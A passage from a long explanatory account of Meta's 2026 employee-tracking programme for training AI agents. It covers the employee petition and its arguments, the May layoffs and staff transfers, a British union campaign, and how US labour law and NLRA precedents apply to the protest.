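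These were the most specific safeguards Meta offered in April, and each leaves a gap. A tool that never opens a file can still take a screenshot of one that is open in a listed app. The phrase "during training" suggests that Meta masked the data only after collecting it, in which case the stored recordings were unmasked. Such masking would protect against a model later repeating someone's salary to a stranger, but not against a person who can open the recordings.

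Masking the screen would not by itself remove what people typed, because a model trained by imitation learns to predict actions that include typing a message. To keep a private chat out of the model, Meta would have needed a separate filter for typed text. It told employees that it protected "sensitive content", but not whether software or people decided what was sensitive, how often the filter missed something, or whether it worked before the data left the laptop. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) notes that Stone did not specify which types of data Meta would exclude.

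"Very tight access control" means that somebody has access. Meta did not say who, whether that included contractors or an employee's own managers, or whether it kept a record of who looked at what. Zuckerberg's statement that no human was looking at the data could be true even if the system allowed people to look. This became important in June, when it emerged that staff across the company could open the data.

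Meta also did not say how long it would keep the recordings. With layoffs a month away, employees could not tell whether Meta would keep a laid-off worker's messages and keystrokes or continue to train models on them.

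## The petition and its arguments, May 2026

In April, employees had used Meta's own message boards to object to the tracking. About 7 May, some of them started a petition on a separate website, where colleagues signed with their names and job titles, though a few gave only a first name. Many signers were software engineers, but designers, data-centre staff and at least one lawyer also signed. Signing took some courage because layoffs were due on 20 May. Engadget reported that the organisers cited the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) to reassure colleagues that the law protected them.

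### What the petitioners demanded

The petitioners addressed "Mark and Meta Leadership" and demanded that Meta "not collect employee 'computer-use' data for the purposes of training AI Models". They wanted a clear commitment that covered full-time employees, contingent workers and interns, and they did not limit it to the United States, although the Model Capability Initiative ran only there. A copy from 21 May, *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, has the full text.

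The petitioners listed six kinds of data: keystrokes, mouse movements and usage patterns, interactions with the screen, device habits, patterns of navigation and behaviour, and whatever the screen showed. The entries overlap considerably, but the vaguer ones cover more than raw recordings. Meta could delete recordings of keystrokes and screen content after a month and still keep any habits and patterns extracted from them. The petitioners ruled out both kinds of data and added that the list was not complete.

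The demand did not cover other monitoring, such as the checks for leaks that Meta's security staff had run on laptops for years.

The petition's demand was also stricter than its arguments required. Most of the text is about consent, and recording only volunteers would answer that complaint, but the demand, taken literally, rules out recording volunteers too. This mattered later, when Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if MCI came back. The organisers did not soften the demand in the meantime, and a copy from 22 June, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, has the same wording.

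More surprisingly, the petitioners did not mention layoffs or the possibility that agents trained on the recordings would take their jobs, though Business Standard reported that some employees feared this. The omission may have been tactical, since many people at Meta build AI and could object to a recorder on their laptops without objecting to agents.

### The missing privacy review

The petitioners' first complaint was about procedure. Employees had asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out, and in particular whether it had done a "people data review", which the petitioners said Meta required before anyone processed employees' data. They wrote that "no completed privacy reviews were provided".

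The petitioners said that nobody had shown them a review, which is consistent with Bosworth's statement in April that there had been one. Bosworth had been unsure what kind of review employees were asking about, and the petition named it. Neither he nor Kasriel, in the June memo that Quartz (2026) quotes, said whether Meta had carried out that kind of review.

Meta may have had a reason to keep the document private, since such reviews often contain legal advice. But it could have published a summary, or just confirmed that the required review had taken place and when. On the evidence they had in May, the petitioners were right to say that Meta had asked for trust without showing that it had done the review, but they could not have concluded that there was no review.

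### The executives' opt-out

The petitioners also called the planned safeguards vague and doubted that Meta's leaders believed in them, citing a "selective opt-out afforded to executives".

This claim has the least support of any in the petition. The petitioners named no executive and cited no document. Bosworth had said there was no way to opt out on a work laptop, though he may have been describing only the rule for ordinary staff.

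Even if the exemption existed, it would not necessarily show a lack of confidence. An executive's screen may display unpublished financial results or talks about buying another company, and a cautious legal department would want that material in as few databases as possible, however secure they were. But that would mean Meta considered some material too sensitive to record, and such material also appears on the screens of recruiters, lawyers and people who handle sick leave. So the claim, if true, is better evidence of unequal treatment than of what the executives privately thought.

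### Whether capturing sensitive data was inevitable

The petitioners argued that the way MCI worked made it "inevitable" that Meta would collect and store Social Security numbers, health information and other confidential data. Business Standard reports that employees also worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details.

"Inevitable" is a strong word, but some arithmetic supports it. Suppose that 10,000 employees each bring up five sensitive items a day in the recorded apps, and that a filter catches 99.9 percent of them. (These numbers are invented. Meta published no error rate for its filter.) The filter then misses

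$$10{,}000 \times 5 \times 0.001 = 50$$

items a day. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting through even one day without any is $0.999^{50{,}000}$, or about 2 in 10 sextillion. A much better filter would lower the number of misses, but at this scale it would have to be practically perfect to bring them to zero.

Details that emerged in June show that Meta had collected and stored at least some of the data the petitioners had feared it would. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that an internal security notice listed "private conversations" and "people and performance data" among the data that MCI had left open to staff. eWeek notes that the documents did not describe every category in detail, so they do not show whether the records included Social Security numbers or medical information.

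The laptops belong to Meta, and employees who want to keep their shopping and banking private can do both at home. Bosworth made roughly this argument about personal email. It works much less well for immigration papers, because an engineer on a work visa depends on the employer for the visa and will often handle the paperwork through a work account. Documents about payroll, health insurance and medical leave are also on work computers because of the job, and employees can't simply move them to a phone.

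### Meta's earlier data failures

The petitioners cited two earlier failures to show that their fears were reasonable. In 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million (£75 million) for storing users' passwords in plain text, which anyone who opened the file could read. The commission found four breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. In March 2026, a month before Meta announced MCI, an AI agent at the company gave an employee wrong instructions. The employee followed them and exposed sensitive user data to other staff.

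Neither case involved employees' data, and a company can learn from a fine, so the password case alone would be weak evidence of how Meta would behave in 2026. The March leak is stronger evidence because it was recent and an AI agent had helped cause it, and MCI was meant to produce agents that would do far more of the company's work.

In both cases the danger also came from inside the company, though the petitioners did not spell this out. Staff with access to the system can read plain-text passwords even if no hacker gets in, and the March leak was to employees. Meta had promised tight access control for the MCI recordings without saying who could open them, and the two cases gave employees a reason to press for an answer. The problem in June was with access, so the argument from these cases was the petition's best as a forecast.

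The petitioners also mentioned the rights that California's privacy laws give employees over their data.

### Consent and exploitation

Finally, the petitioners made the moral argument that companies "of any size" should not be allowed to exploit employees by "nonconsensually extracting their data for the purposes of AI training". They used Zuckerberg's own words to support their case. He had told staff to "feel empowered to speak up" in a passage about the company's code of conduct, and had said on an earnings call that people would be "more important in the future, not less". The petitioners argued that AI that is supposed to empower people can't be built by ignoring whether those people agree.

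Meta's staff had already consented, for most legal purposes, to monitoring of their work laptops. The word "nonconsensually" is therefore accurate only if agreeing to one use of a recording is not agreeing to another. That view is reasonable, because someone who accepts that the security team may search their laptop after a leak has not obviously accepted that their typing may be used to train a model. The petitioners complained of "repurposing" as well as collecting, which suggests they had this distinction in mind.

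Meta pays for its engineers' time and owns the code they write, so it could argue that it was only learning from its own property. This argument is quite convincing for some of the recordings. If an engineer corrects an agent's code in Meta's editor, the correction is part of the job, and Meta would keep it with or without MCI. But MCI also recorded private chats and half-written emails to doctors, and the argument doesn't apply to these because they aren't work product.

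One reply to the protesters is that anyone who dislikes the terms can leave. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a Meta employee in London who considered quitting but decided to do something about the situation instead. MCI did not record British staff, but the employee disliked the way Meta was treating people. The employee said colleagues had long regarded high pay with some chance of a layoff as a "fair deal", but one that did not include invasive monitoring and a lack of respect.

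This is a decent answer to the objection. People who took a job on one set of terms may try to keep those terms before quitting, and their employer is free to refuse. Leaving had also become harder. By Bansal's count, more than 150,000 technology workers had lost their jobs in the first half of 2026. A Google engineer told her that he and his colleagues used to have several other jobs they could go to, but no longer did. An employee who resigned would also escape the recorder only until the next employer installed one, which is presumably why the petitioners wrote about companies in general.

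Whether this amounts to exploitation depends on what employees' salaries cover. If they cover anything an employee does on a work computer, Meta had already paid for what it took. If they cover only the work, Meta took something extra that it considered valuable, without offering money or a chance to refuse. The petitioners did not ask for money. They could have pointed out that asking people first is workable, since the OpenCUA project did so with its annotators.

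### The engineer's post

In the week after the petition appeared, a Meta engineer wrote an internal post about MCI. Nearly 20,000 colleagues saw it, according to Futurism, which took the figure and the quotations here from WIRED. The engineer first gave a privacy objection, calling it the selfish reason: "I don't want my screen scraped". The larger reason was that the engineer did not want to live in a world where people, "employees or otherwise", "are exploited for their training data".

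The engineer also raised points the petition had left out, saying that layoffs, budget cuts and years of pressure for efficiency had produced "a growing sense of dread" and that MCI was "a microcosm" of AI development as a whole. The engineer conceded that MCI was only "a small turn of the temperature knob" but considered it typical of the systems "that people will be compelled to build".

That last phrase widens the complaint to include harm to other people. The petition presents employees as people whose data Meta takes, while the post also presents them as people who will have to build such systems for use on others. Better filters and tighter access would do much to address the privacy complaint but would not address this one, because even perfectly secure recordings would still be used to train a model on people who had no say.

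A commentary from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, argues that close monitoring was already familiar to delivery workers, but that Meta was using the data to train agents to do office work on their own, so employees were helping to build their replacements. This roughly matches Bosworth's stated aim, although it is doubtful how much the recordings would have contributed. It is less clear that this purpose makes the recording wrong. Employers have long asked staff to write manuals and train successors, sometimes just before making them redundant. People resent this, but they at least know what they are handing over and can decide how well to explain it, a choice that MCI did not give Meta's employees.

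In May, a software engineer, possibly the same one, urged colleagues to sign the petition in a post that drew more than 2,000 likes. "AI is a freight train, but the future is not a foregone conclusion", the engineer wrote, adding that it was not too late to slow down and think about how society wanted to proceed. The New York Times quoted the post in a report that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).

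### Whether Meta's staff had any right to complain

A common response outside the company was to laugh, because Meta earns its money from advertising that depends on tracking what people do, and the people who ran that tracking were now objecting to being tracked themselves. Boing Boing's *Meta is tracking its employees' every mouse click — and they're mad* (2026) reports "a good belly laugh" at the news. Futurism was more sympathetic but still found the employees' shock "a little rich", and brought up Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data on millions of Facebook users without their consent.

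This fails as an argument against the petition. If taking people's data without meaningful consent is wrong, it is also wrong when Meta does it to engineers, whatever the engineers did in the past. Many of the people MCI recorded, such as contractors who maintain servers, had little influence over the advertising business.

The two kinds of tracking also differ in important ways. People can delete Instagram without losing their income. MCI also logged what employees typed in their email and code editors, whereas an advertising system mostly needs data on which posts and products hold a person's attention. Neither difference excuses tracking users, though, and users had no chat thread where they could ask Meta's chief technology officer how to opt out, as employees did.

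The objection does have force on consistency, because a principle against extracting people's data for AI without their consent is hard to limit to Meta's own workers. It would also apply to any Facebook or Instagram posts that Meta used for training without asking the people who wrote them. The petitioners did not address this, and mentioned users only as victims of earlier leaks. By writing "employees or otherwise", the engineer accepted the wider principle, at least in outline, and so had a better answer to the charge of hypocrisy than the petitioners did.

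Another, more practical reply is that Meta's engineers are well paid and harder to replace than most workers. If they could not refuse this kind of recording, call-centre workers would have very little chance of doing so, whatever anyone thought of Meta.

### How many people signed

More than 1,000 people had signed the petition by 20 May, less than two weeks after it appeared, according to the Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) and The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* both report more than 1,500 signatures in early June. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article in The Straits Times, reports more than 1,600 at the start of July.

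| Date of report (2026) | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | more than 1,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 3 June | more than 1,500 | Toohey |
| 17 June | more than 1,600 | Bansal |
| 1 July | more than 1,600 | The Straits Times |
| 15 September | more than 1,800 | Business Standard |

The figures are rounded, and some reporters may have repeated an earlier count, so the table is only a rough guide to how quickly people signed. Most signatories seem to have signed in the first four weeks.

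Some websites give a far higher number. An automatically updated news page with the same headline as Boing Boing's article, *Meta is tracking its employees' every mouse click — and they're mad*, puts the signatures at nearly 20,000, which would have been a quarter of Meta's worldwide workforce. Nearly 20,000 people saw the engineer's post. That is probably why Boing Boing wrote that the petition had "circulated to nearly 20,000 coworkers", and the automatic summary probably then listed those coworkers as signers.

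The 1,800 signatures equal 2.3 percent of the 78,865 employees Meta had at the end of 2025. That probably understates support among the people MCI recorded, because the headcount includes staff in countries where MCI never ran. The percentage is also inexact because contingent workers, whom companies don't normally include in their headcount, could sign too. On 20 May the Times counted about twice as many likes on the post urging people to sign as signatures on the petition. Liking a colleague's post on an internal forum was much easier than signing, which put a person's name and job title on a public website in the month of a mass layoff.

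## The flyers, the layoffs and the British union drive, May 2026

On Tuesday, 12 May, less than a week after the petition went online, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers in Meta's offices. The flyers included the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and an appeal to sign the petition. Reuters saw photographs of the flyers from several US offices (Paul, 2026). Bansal reports at least five offices, and The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that some were in California and New York.

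The flyers are weak evidence of how many employees were angry, because a handful of people could have distributed them at five offices. But they could reach colleagues who never read the internal forums, and anyone who found one could sign the petition on a phone instead of a recorded laptop. Reuters called the flyers the most visible sign so far of a labour movement forming inside Meta, in a report RTÉ also published as *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act.

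When Reuters asked Meta about the flyers, Andy Stone pointed to the company's April statement that its models needed real examples of how people use computers. In that statement, Meta explained why it wanted the data, which employees already knew, but did not address consent.

It is less clear whether Meta took any flyers down. The Free Press Journal wrote on 19 May that the company had "reportedly" been removing some, with less success in the bathrooms, but named no source. Eight employees told the New York Times that the petition was still hanging on office walls in the week of the layoffs, so if Meta did remove any flyers, it missed some. The Free Press Journal also wrote that some employees protested more quietly by refusing to install the MCI software and putting up with a persistent notification.

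### Waiting for the layoffs

In March, Reuters first reported Meta's plan for mass layoffs. Executives did not mention the plan for more than a month, and many employees replied to executives' posts on Workplace, Meta's internal message board, with pictures of elephants, a reference to the elephant in the room. Meta confirmed the plan on 23 April, two days after it announced MCI.

Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, wrote in the April memo that Meta would lay off about 8,000 people on 20 May and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. According to NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), she called this "unwelcome news" that "puts everyone in an uneasy state", but thought it best to confirm it, given the circumstances. Employees did not yet know who would lose their jobs, and some called the wait "28 days of hell", according to Kotaku, a video game news site.

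In the week of the flyers, Bosworth took questions from staff. He told them "a tremendous number" of employees were anxious about their futures, according to a recording the Times reviewed. "It's all bad. I'm not going to try to sugarcoat that", he said. His tone was much more sympathetic than in his April replies about the tracking.

On Monday, 18 May, Gale wrote in an internal document that Meta would move 7,000 employees to new AI work and remove some management jobs, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Together with the layoffs, these changes affected 15,000 people, or 19 percent of the 77,986 Meta employed at the end of March. Gale wrote that many parts of the company could now work in smaller teams with fewer layers of management. She expected this to make Meta more productive and "make the work more rewarding",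 according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

### Zuckerberg's leaked remarks

The next day, More Perfect Union published the recording of Zuckerberg's meeting with staff on 30 April, in which he said they were more intelligent than contractors. Its caption described Zuckerberg telling employees "that he's training AI on them ahead of mass layoffs". The recording spread quickly, less than a day before the first dismissals.

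Kotaku's article is a furious attack on Zuckerberg, but it includes a long transcript of his answer. The employee's question began "I know layoffs are top of mind" and then turned to the tracking. Zuckerberg replied that "the AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". He called the idea that his staff would produce better data than contractors a "basic insight and hypothesis". "Hypothesis" is more accurate than "insight", since MCI was nine days old and Meta had published no results showing that recordings of its engineers made better training data. Later in the answer, he conceded that Meta should have communicated the programme better.

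The Indian broadcaster NDTV could not tell whether the clip was genuine or a deepfake, and Meta had not confirmed it by 20 May. It is very probably genuine, since Reuters had listened to the same meeting and reported on it that day, and employees who spoke to WIRED described the same comparison with contractors.

Kotaku also claims, wrongly, that the staff were "unknowingly" training Meta's AI. Meta had told them about MCI in a memo nine days before the meeting, but they had no way to refuse.

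### The layoffs of 20 May

The first emails went out in Singapore at 4 a.m. local time on Wednesday, 20 May. Employees in Britain, the United States and elsewhere received theirs early that morning, local time. Gale had asked people to work from home, so the offices were mostly empty. That Monday, some employees had collected free snacks and laptop chargers in case they lost their jobs by the end of the week. In New York, hundreds planned to meet for drinks on Tuesday evening to "commiserate or celebrate, pick your poison", according to an invitation quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

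Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin confirmed during the day that the company had notified everyone affected. She would not say which teams were growing or shrinking, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026).

The 7,000 transferred employees went to four groups. Applied AI Engineering and a part of the Agent Transformation Accelerator would build agents, and Central Analytics would measure productivity and the agents' development. Gale promised to give details of the fourth, Enterprise Solutions, later. Some of these employees had already moved, and others learned of their transfer on the day of the layoffs.

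Employees called transfers into the Applied AI Engineering group a "draft". Maher Saba, a vice president of engineering, ran the group, which had about 50 workers per manager. The Times reports that it had around 2,000 people by 20 May, while IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'* gives a later figure of about 6,500, which would include many of the May transfers. Meta instructed managers to present the group as a priority that came "directly from Mark" and told them that joining was not optional. Common Dreams writes that people who volunteered for the group were safe from the layoffs. The Times mentions the same protection but doesn't say that anyone volunteered, and its account of the email to managers makes it doubtful that they did.

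Transferred engineers kept their salaries but could no longer choose what to work on. Some of the drafted employees told Bansal that the new job involved labelling data for Meta's AI model, the kind of work that Scale AI's contractors used to do. One asked in an internal chat, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?"

### Morale

The question was only partly a joke, since several employees told WIRED they were quietly hoping to lose their jobs to get the severance package. IBTimes UK reported that the package included 16 weeks of pay and 18 months of health cover, which is valuable in the United States because most working-age people there get their insurance through an employer. An Instagram employee said everyone except the executives was unhappy.

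WIRED interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, and the Times spoke to 13. Even if no one talked to both, that is fewer than one in a thousand of Meta's staff, and people who are content at work seldom contact reporters. The interviews are good evidence of the unhappy employees' complaints, but they don't reliably show how many employees were unhappy.

Bosworth's own assessment is more telling because he had reason to play down the problem. On 2 June he told staff that morale had perhaps been worse at some point in his 20 years at the company, but that the current low was "definitely up there", according to The Dallas Express (2026), which took the quotation from Business Insider. He compared the mood to the period after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

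It is hard to say how much of this was due to MCI. In six weeks, employees had learned of the recorder, the layoffs and the forced transfers, and those who complained to reporters usually complained about all three. Meta had also just earned $26.8 billion in three months, one of its best quarters ever, so employees may have found the layoffs harder to forgive than they would have at a struggling company.

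### Were employees training their replacements?

Many employees believed that by letting Meta record them, they were helping to build the software that would take their jobs. The petitioners had left this fear out of the petition, but Reuters found it throughout the internal forums, and most outside accounts lead with it.

The employees' conclusion was a natural one, with a lot to support it. Bosworth had told staff in April that he wanted agents to do most of the work. According to Reuters, Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator both aimed to build agents that could independently do tasks that Meta's staff were then doing. Four employees told the Times that Saba's group would build its tools with the MCI data. In her memo of 18 May, Gale connected the smaller teams to AI, writing that many leaders had used "AI native design principles" in reorganising. Meta had also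 confirmed the layoffs two days after announcing the recorder.

But it is almost certainly wrong as an explanation of the May layoffs. Reuters reported the layoff plan in March, before Meta had begun recording anyone for MCI. By 20 May the company had at most about a month of recordings. Meta still had to turn those into training examples and test the resulting agent before relying on it for real work. Nobody has produced an example of an agent trained on MCI data doing the job of someone who was laid off.

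At the April meeting, Zuckerberg gave a different reason for the layoffs. He told staff that Meta had two large costs, computing infrastructure and people, so spending more on one left less for the other, Paul reported. He said that getting employees to work more efficiently with AI "is not the thing that's driving layoffs" and that the cuts were unrelated to the effort to build agents. Gale had similarly written a week earlier that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making".

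A rough calculation shows how far that explanation goes. Suppose that each of the 8,000 jobs cost Meta $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits. (The figure is invented, though not a wild one for a company with so many engineers.) The saving is then

$$8{,}000 \times \$400{,}000 = \$3.2 \text{ billion}$$

a year, before severance. In April, Meta had raised its forecast for capital expenditure in 2026 by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. On these numbers the layoffs would pay for about a third of the increase, and between 2 and 3 percent of the total. That is enough for "offset" to be an honest word, but Meta could clearly have built its data centres and kept the 8,000 people too, at the price of a somewhat lower profit.

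Zuckerberg also had an interest in separating the layoffs from the agents, since he needed the remaining employees to help build the agents. His account fits poorly with the Reuters investigation that The Pragmatic Engineer summarised, which reported that Meta had considered shrinking many teams by 60 percent on the assumption that AI would make up the difference. If that is right, Meta decided how many people it could do without partly on the basis of efficiency gains that it expected from AI but may not yet have seen, even if this was not the main reason for the cuts.

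His explanation isn't much comfort to employees either. If it is true, 8,000 people still lost their jobs because of AI, through its effect on Meta's budget rather than through automation.

The fear makes more sense as a prediction about later years. At the same meeting, Zuckerberg would not rule out further cuts. He said that efficiency was not behind the layoffs, then added that "we'll see how all this stuff trends". Platformer judged that MCI might eventually replace employees if it worked. Even then, agents take over tasks before whole jobs. If they did a fifth of a ten-person team's work, Meta could cut two people or have all ten get more done, and the recordings would not affect which it chose. Gale's memo gave employees some reason to expect the cuts.

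An employee who blocked the recorder would have protected their own privacy but not their job, because one engineer's clicks make almost no difference to a model trained on thousands of people's. Employees who wanted to slow the agents' development had to stop the programme for everyone, which may be one reason that people who could avoid the software also signed a petition against it.

### The British union drive

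By 12 May, a group of Meta employees in Britain had begun recruiting colleagues into United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union. They set up a website at Leanin.uk, named after *Lean In*, a book about women in the workplace by Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer. UTAW confirmed the campaign to Reuters.

One of the organisers, a worker in London, told Bansal that they began by changing their name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and discussing the options with colleagues. They contacted every union they could before settling on UTAW. By mid-June hundreds of people had signed up, and the organiser wanted thousands, enough to "actually change what the company is doing".

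Meta did not run MCI in Britain, but the Leanin.uk site gave AI surveillance as the main reason to join the union, according to The Free Press Journal. The software could still capture messages that British employees sent to colleagues in the United States. An agent trained on recordings from California could also take over the same task in London, so keeping the software off British laptops did not protect British jobs. A union is also easier to organise before a company introduces such software than afterwards.

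The layoffs covered Britain too, so the other grievances applied there directly. Eleanor Payne, an organiser with UTAW, blamed management's "reckless and expensive bets" for job cuts and surveillance, and said staff were being "forced to train the inefficient systems being positioned to replace them". Systems that inefficient would make poor replacements, but the layoffs had just shown that people can lose their jobs because of a bet on AI whether or not it succeeds.

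These were complaints more than demands. The petitioners in the United States asked only for an end to the recording. The British organisers wanted a permanent body that could negotiate over Meta's future actions, and British law provided a way to establish one.

The London worker told Bansal that they needed only 500 sign-ups for recognition, which would oblige Meta to bargain with the union over pay, hours and holidays. Meta has about 5,000 employees in Britain, and the number probably comes from the rule that a union must normally have 10 percent of the workers concerned as members before it can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body, to order recognition. But to win recognition, a union generally has to show majority support, through its membership or in a ballot, so the organiser's target of thousands was much closer to what the campaign would need.

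The timing was good. Earlier in May, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain had voted to unionise to oppose military uses of the company's AI. Emily Mazo, who studies collective action in the technology industry at Columbia University, told Bansal that until about 2019 tech workers mostly protested about outside matters such as immigration policy and government contracts. Employers ignored them or retaliated, and many workers concluded that their interests differed from their bosses'. They then turned to their own working conditions, and the layoffs that began in late 2022 made them feel far less secure.

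In September, Meta signed its first access agreement with a British union, choosing Prospect rather than UTAW. Prospect represents more than 160,000 workers in many industries and already had members at Meta, according to Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*. The agreement lets Prospect speak to all 5,000 of Meta's British employees about joining (Telecompaper; Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access*). Access falls well short of recognition because it doesn't require Meta to negotiate with the union.

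## Whether US labour law protects the petition and the flyers

The flyers and the petition told Meta's employees that the law protects them if they organise to improve their working conditions, Engadget reported. That is an accurate summary of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) for most of the people who signed. But the Act does not protect managers, Meta has some say over where people leave flyers, and anyone it punished illegally would depend on a federal agency that can take years to decide a case. The employees who described the mood to the New York Times in May still feared retaliation and stayed anonymous for that reason, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

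### Sections 7 and 8(a)(1)

The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not private companies, so a company can normally fire an at-will employee over an opinion. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) makes an exception for employees who act together. Section 7, as printed in the National Labor Relations Board's *National Labor Relations Act* (1935), gives them the right to form unions, bargain collectively and take part in other "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) forbids an employer to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who use that right. The Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, applies this to threats and demotions as well as dismissals. Executives may still argue back, provided they don't threaten anyone or offer favours, so Bosworth's curt replies in April were almost certainly lawful.

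Whether the law protects a protester depends on whether they are an employee under the Act, whether they acted with colleagues or tried to, and whether the protest concerned their working conditions.

Most of Meta's staff clearly count as employees under the Act. High pay doesn't disqualify anyone, and the Act's definition of "professional employee" covers people whose work is mainly intellectual. But the Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, both of whom could sign the petition.

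An action is concerted if employees take it together or on one another's behalf. Under the Board's *Meyers Industries* decisions of the 1980s, this includes one person trying to start a group action. Signing a joint letter clearly qualifies, and so does an engineer's post urging colleagues to sign, even if nobody had responded. An employee who privately told a manager "I don't want this on my laptop" would be making a personal complaint, and would have a much weaker case than colleagues who raised the same complaint together.

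### Protest without a union

Meta's US office staff had no union, but the Act protects them too. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). On 5 January 1959, the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11 °F (about −12 °C), and eight machinists arrived at a workshop whose main furnace had broken down overnight. Several had complained about the cold before, individually and without much effect. This time seven walked out together, and the company's president fired them that morning for breaking a rule against leaving without the foreman's permission.

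The Board ordered the company to take the men back and pay their lost wages. An appeals court refused to enforce the order because the men had left without first making a demand the company could meet. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It said that the men had no representative, so they "had to speak for themselves as best they could", and that Section 7 protected them whether or not they had made a specific demand.

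The company also said it was already repairing the furnace. The justices replied that the walkout might at most have been unwise, and that the wisdom of a protest does not affect whether a labour dispute exists. The company also could not rely on its rule against leaving without permission, because that rule would have prohibited even the most clearly protected walkout.

Meta's petitioners were more cautious than the machinists in *Washington Aluminum*, because they stayed at work and put a specific demand in writing. By the reasoning in that case, they would keep their protection even if Meta had completed a proper privacy review or the recordings were perfectly secure.

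### Working conditions or a business decision

The hardest question is whether an objection to AI training data is about working conditions. Meta could argue that it was deciding how to build a product, and that such decisions belong to management.

The phrase "mutual aid or protection" covers more than employees' dealings with their own employer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), a Texas paper company had refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter. It objected to two parts of the newsletter. One opposed writing the state's "right-to-work" law into the Texas constitution, and the other criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company had no control over either matter, and its own workers already earned more than the minimum. Seven of the nine justices held that the Act protected both parts. Employees may support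 workers at other companies and try to improve their own position through legislatures, courts and agencies as well as through their employer. So the petitioners did not lose protection by writing about companies "of any size" or by including contingent workers employed by other firms.

The recording was arguably a working condition because the software ran on the machines employees needed for their jobs, so someone who refused it could not do the job as before. The Board has treated comparable measures as conditions of employment, including drug tests for current staff in 1989 and hidden cameras in 1997. Emily Mazo, the Columbia researcher, also described the protest to Bansal as one over changed working conditions. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, calls training automation on employees' work a "hidden wage theft". If salaries don't already cover the recordings, the dispute is also about pay,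 which is a basic working condition.

Meta's best reply is that the programme did not change anyone's hours, pay or duties and, as Zuckerberg told staff in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, did not track their performance. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain with a union over whether to close part of its business for purely economic reasons, and choosing training data might seem to be a similar decision.

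The Board has also sometimes refused protection to employees who acted out of concern for other people. In 2004 it ruled against two nurses who had reported excessive heat at their nursing home to a state hotline, because it found they had acted for the residents. Parts of the petition are open to the same objection. According to the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, collecting the data created "security and regulatory risks for Meta", which is a concern about the company's interests. The petition also does not mention layoffs, which would have been an obvious link to the employees' own jobs.

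On balance, the argument for protection is much better. Meta had a business reason for recording people, but employers have business reasons for most changes to working conditions, including drug tests and unheated workshops. *First National Maintenance* limits what an employer must negotiate with a union, but employees may complain about much more than that. In addition, the petition's main demand was that Meta stop recording the people who signed it.

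A petition asking Meta to stop building AI agents altogether would have a weaker claim to legal protection. So would a petition by American employees against military uses of AI, like the DeepMind campaign in Britain. In the engineer's widely read internal post, the objection to having one's own screen recorded is a complaint about the job, while the rest is closer to a political view about technology.

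### Motorola's drug tests

The closest precedent also involved engineers, privacy and a measure that management imposed on everyone. In June 1990, Motorola announced random drug tests for all staff, including those at its plant in Austin, Texas. Several employees joined Citizens Advocating the Protection of Privacy, a group that a Texas Instruments employee had founded the year before. They campaigned for a city ordinance that would severely restrict such tests. Motorola refused to let them hand out the group's literature, even in the cafeteria.

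The Board found that the literature directly related to working conditions, since employees could lose their jobs for refusing a test. In *N.L.R.B. v. Motorola, Inc* (1993), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit declined to enforce that part of the Board's order. It reasoned that an outside political group had planned the distribution to advance its own agenda, and that the group's members had repeatedly said they didn't represent Motorola's employees.

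The same judges upheld the Board's finding on threats. Paco Nathan, a software engineer, testified that his supervisor and a personnel manager had warned him that openly opposing the policy would damage his career. The warnings broke the law even though Motorola never disciplined him and later promoted him. Motorola also conceded that the Act protected T-shirts with the slogan "Just Say No to Drug Testing".

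The petition should be protected even under the Fifth Circuit's approach, because Meta employees wrote it, addressed it to their own management and asked for something management could grant. The ruling could still matter in California, because the Act lets a company appeal against a Board order in any circuit where it does business, and Meta has offices in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit. If an outside privacy group had taken over the campaign, Meta would have had a good reason to appeal there.

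### Flyers, petitions and company messaging

A right to protest does not necessarily apply everywhere on the employer's premises. In *Republic Aviation* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld the Board's rule that employees may campaign on company property in their own time, unless the employer shows that a ban is necessary for production or discipline. In *Eastex*, the Court applied that rule to distributing literature in nonworking areas.

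The Board drew a further line in *Stoddard-Quirk* (1962). Asking a colleague to sign something takes a short conversation, but leaflets can litter a workplace, so employers may keep them out of working areas even during breaks. The two decisions together give these results:

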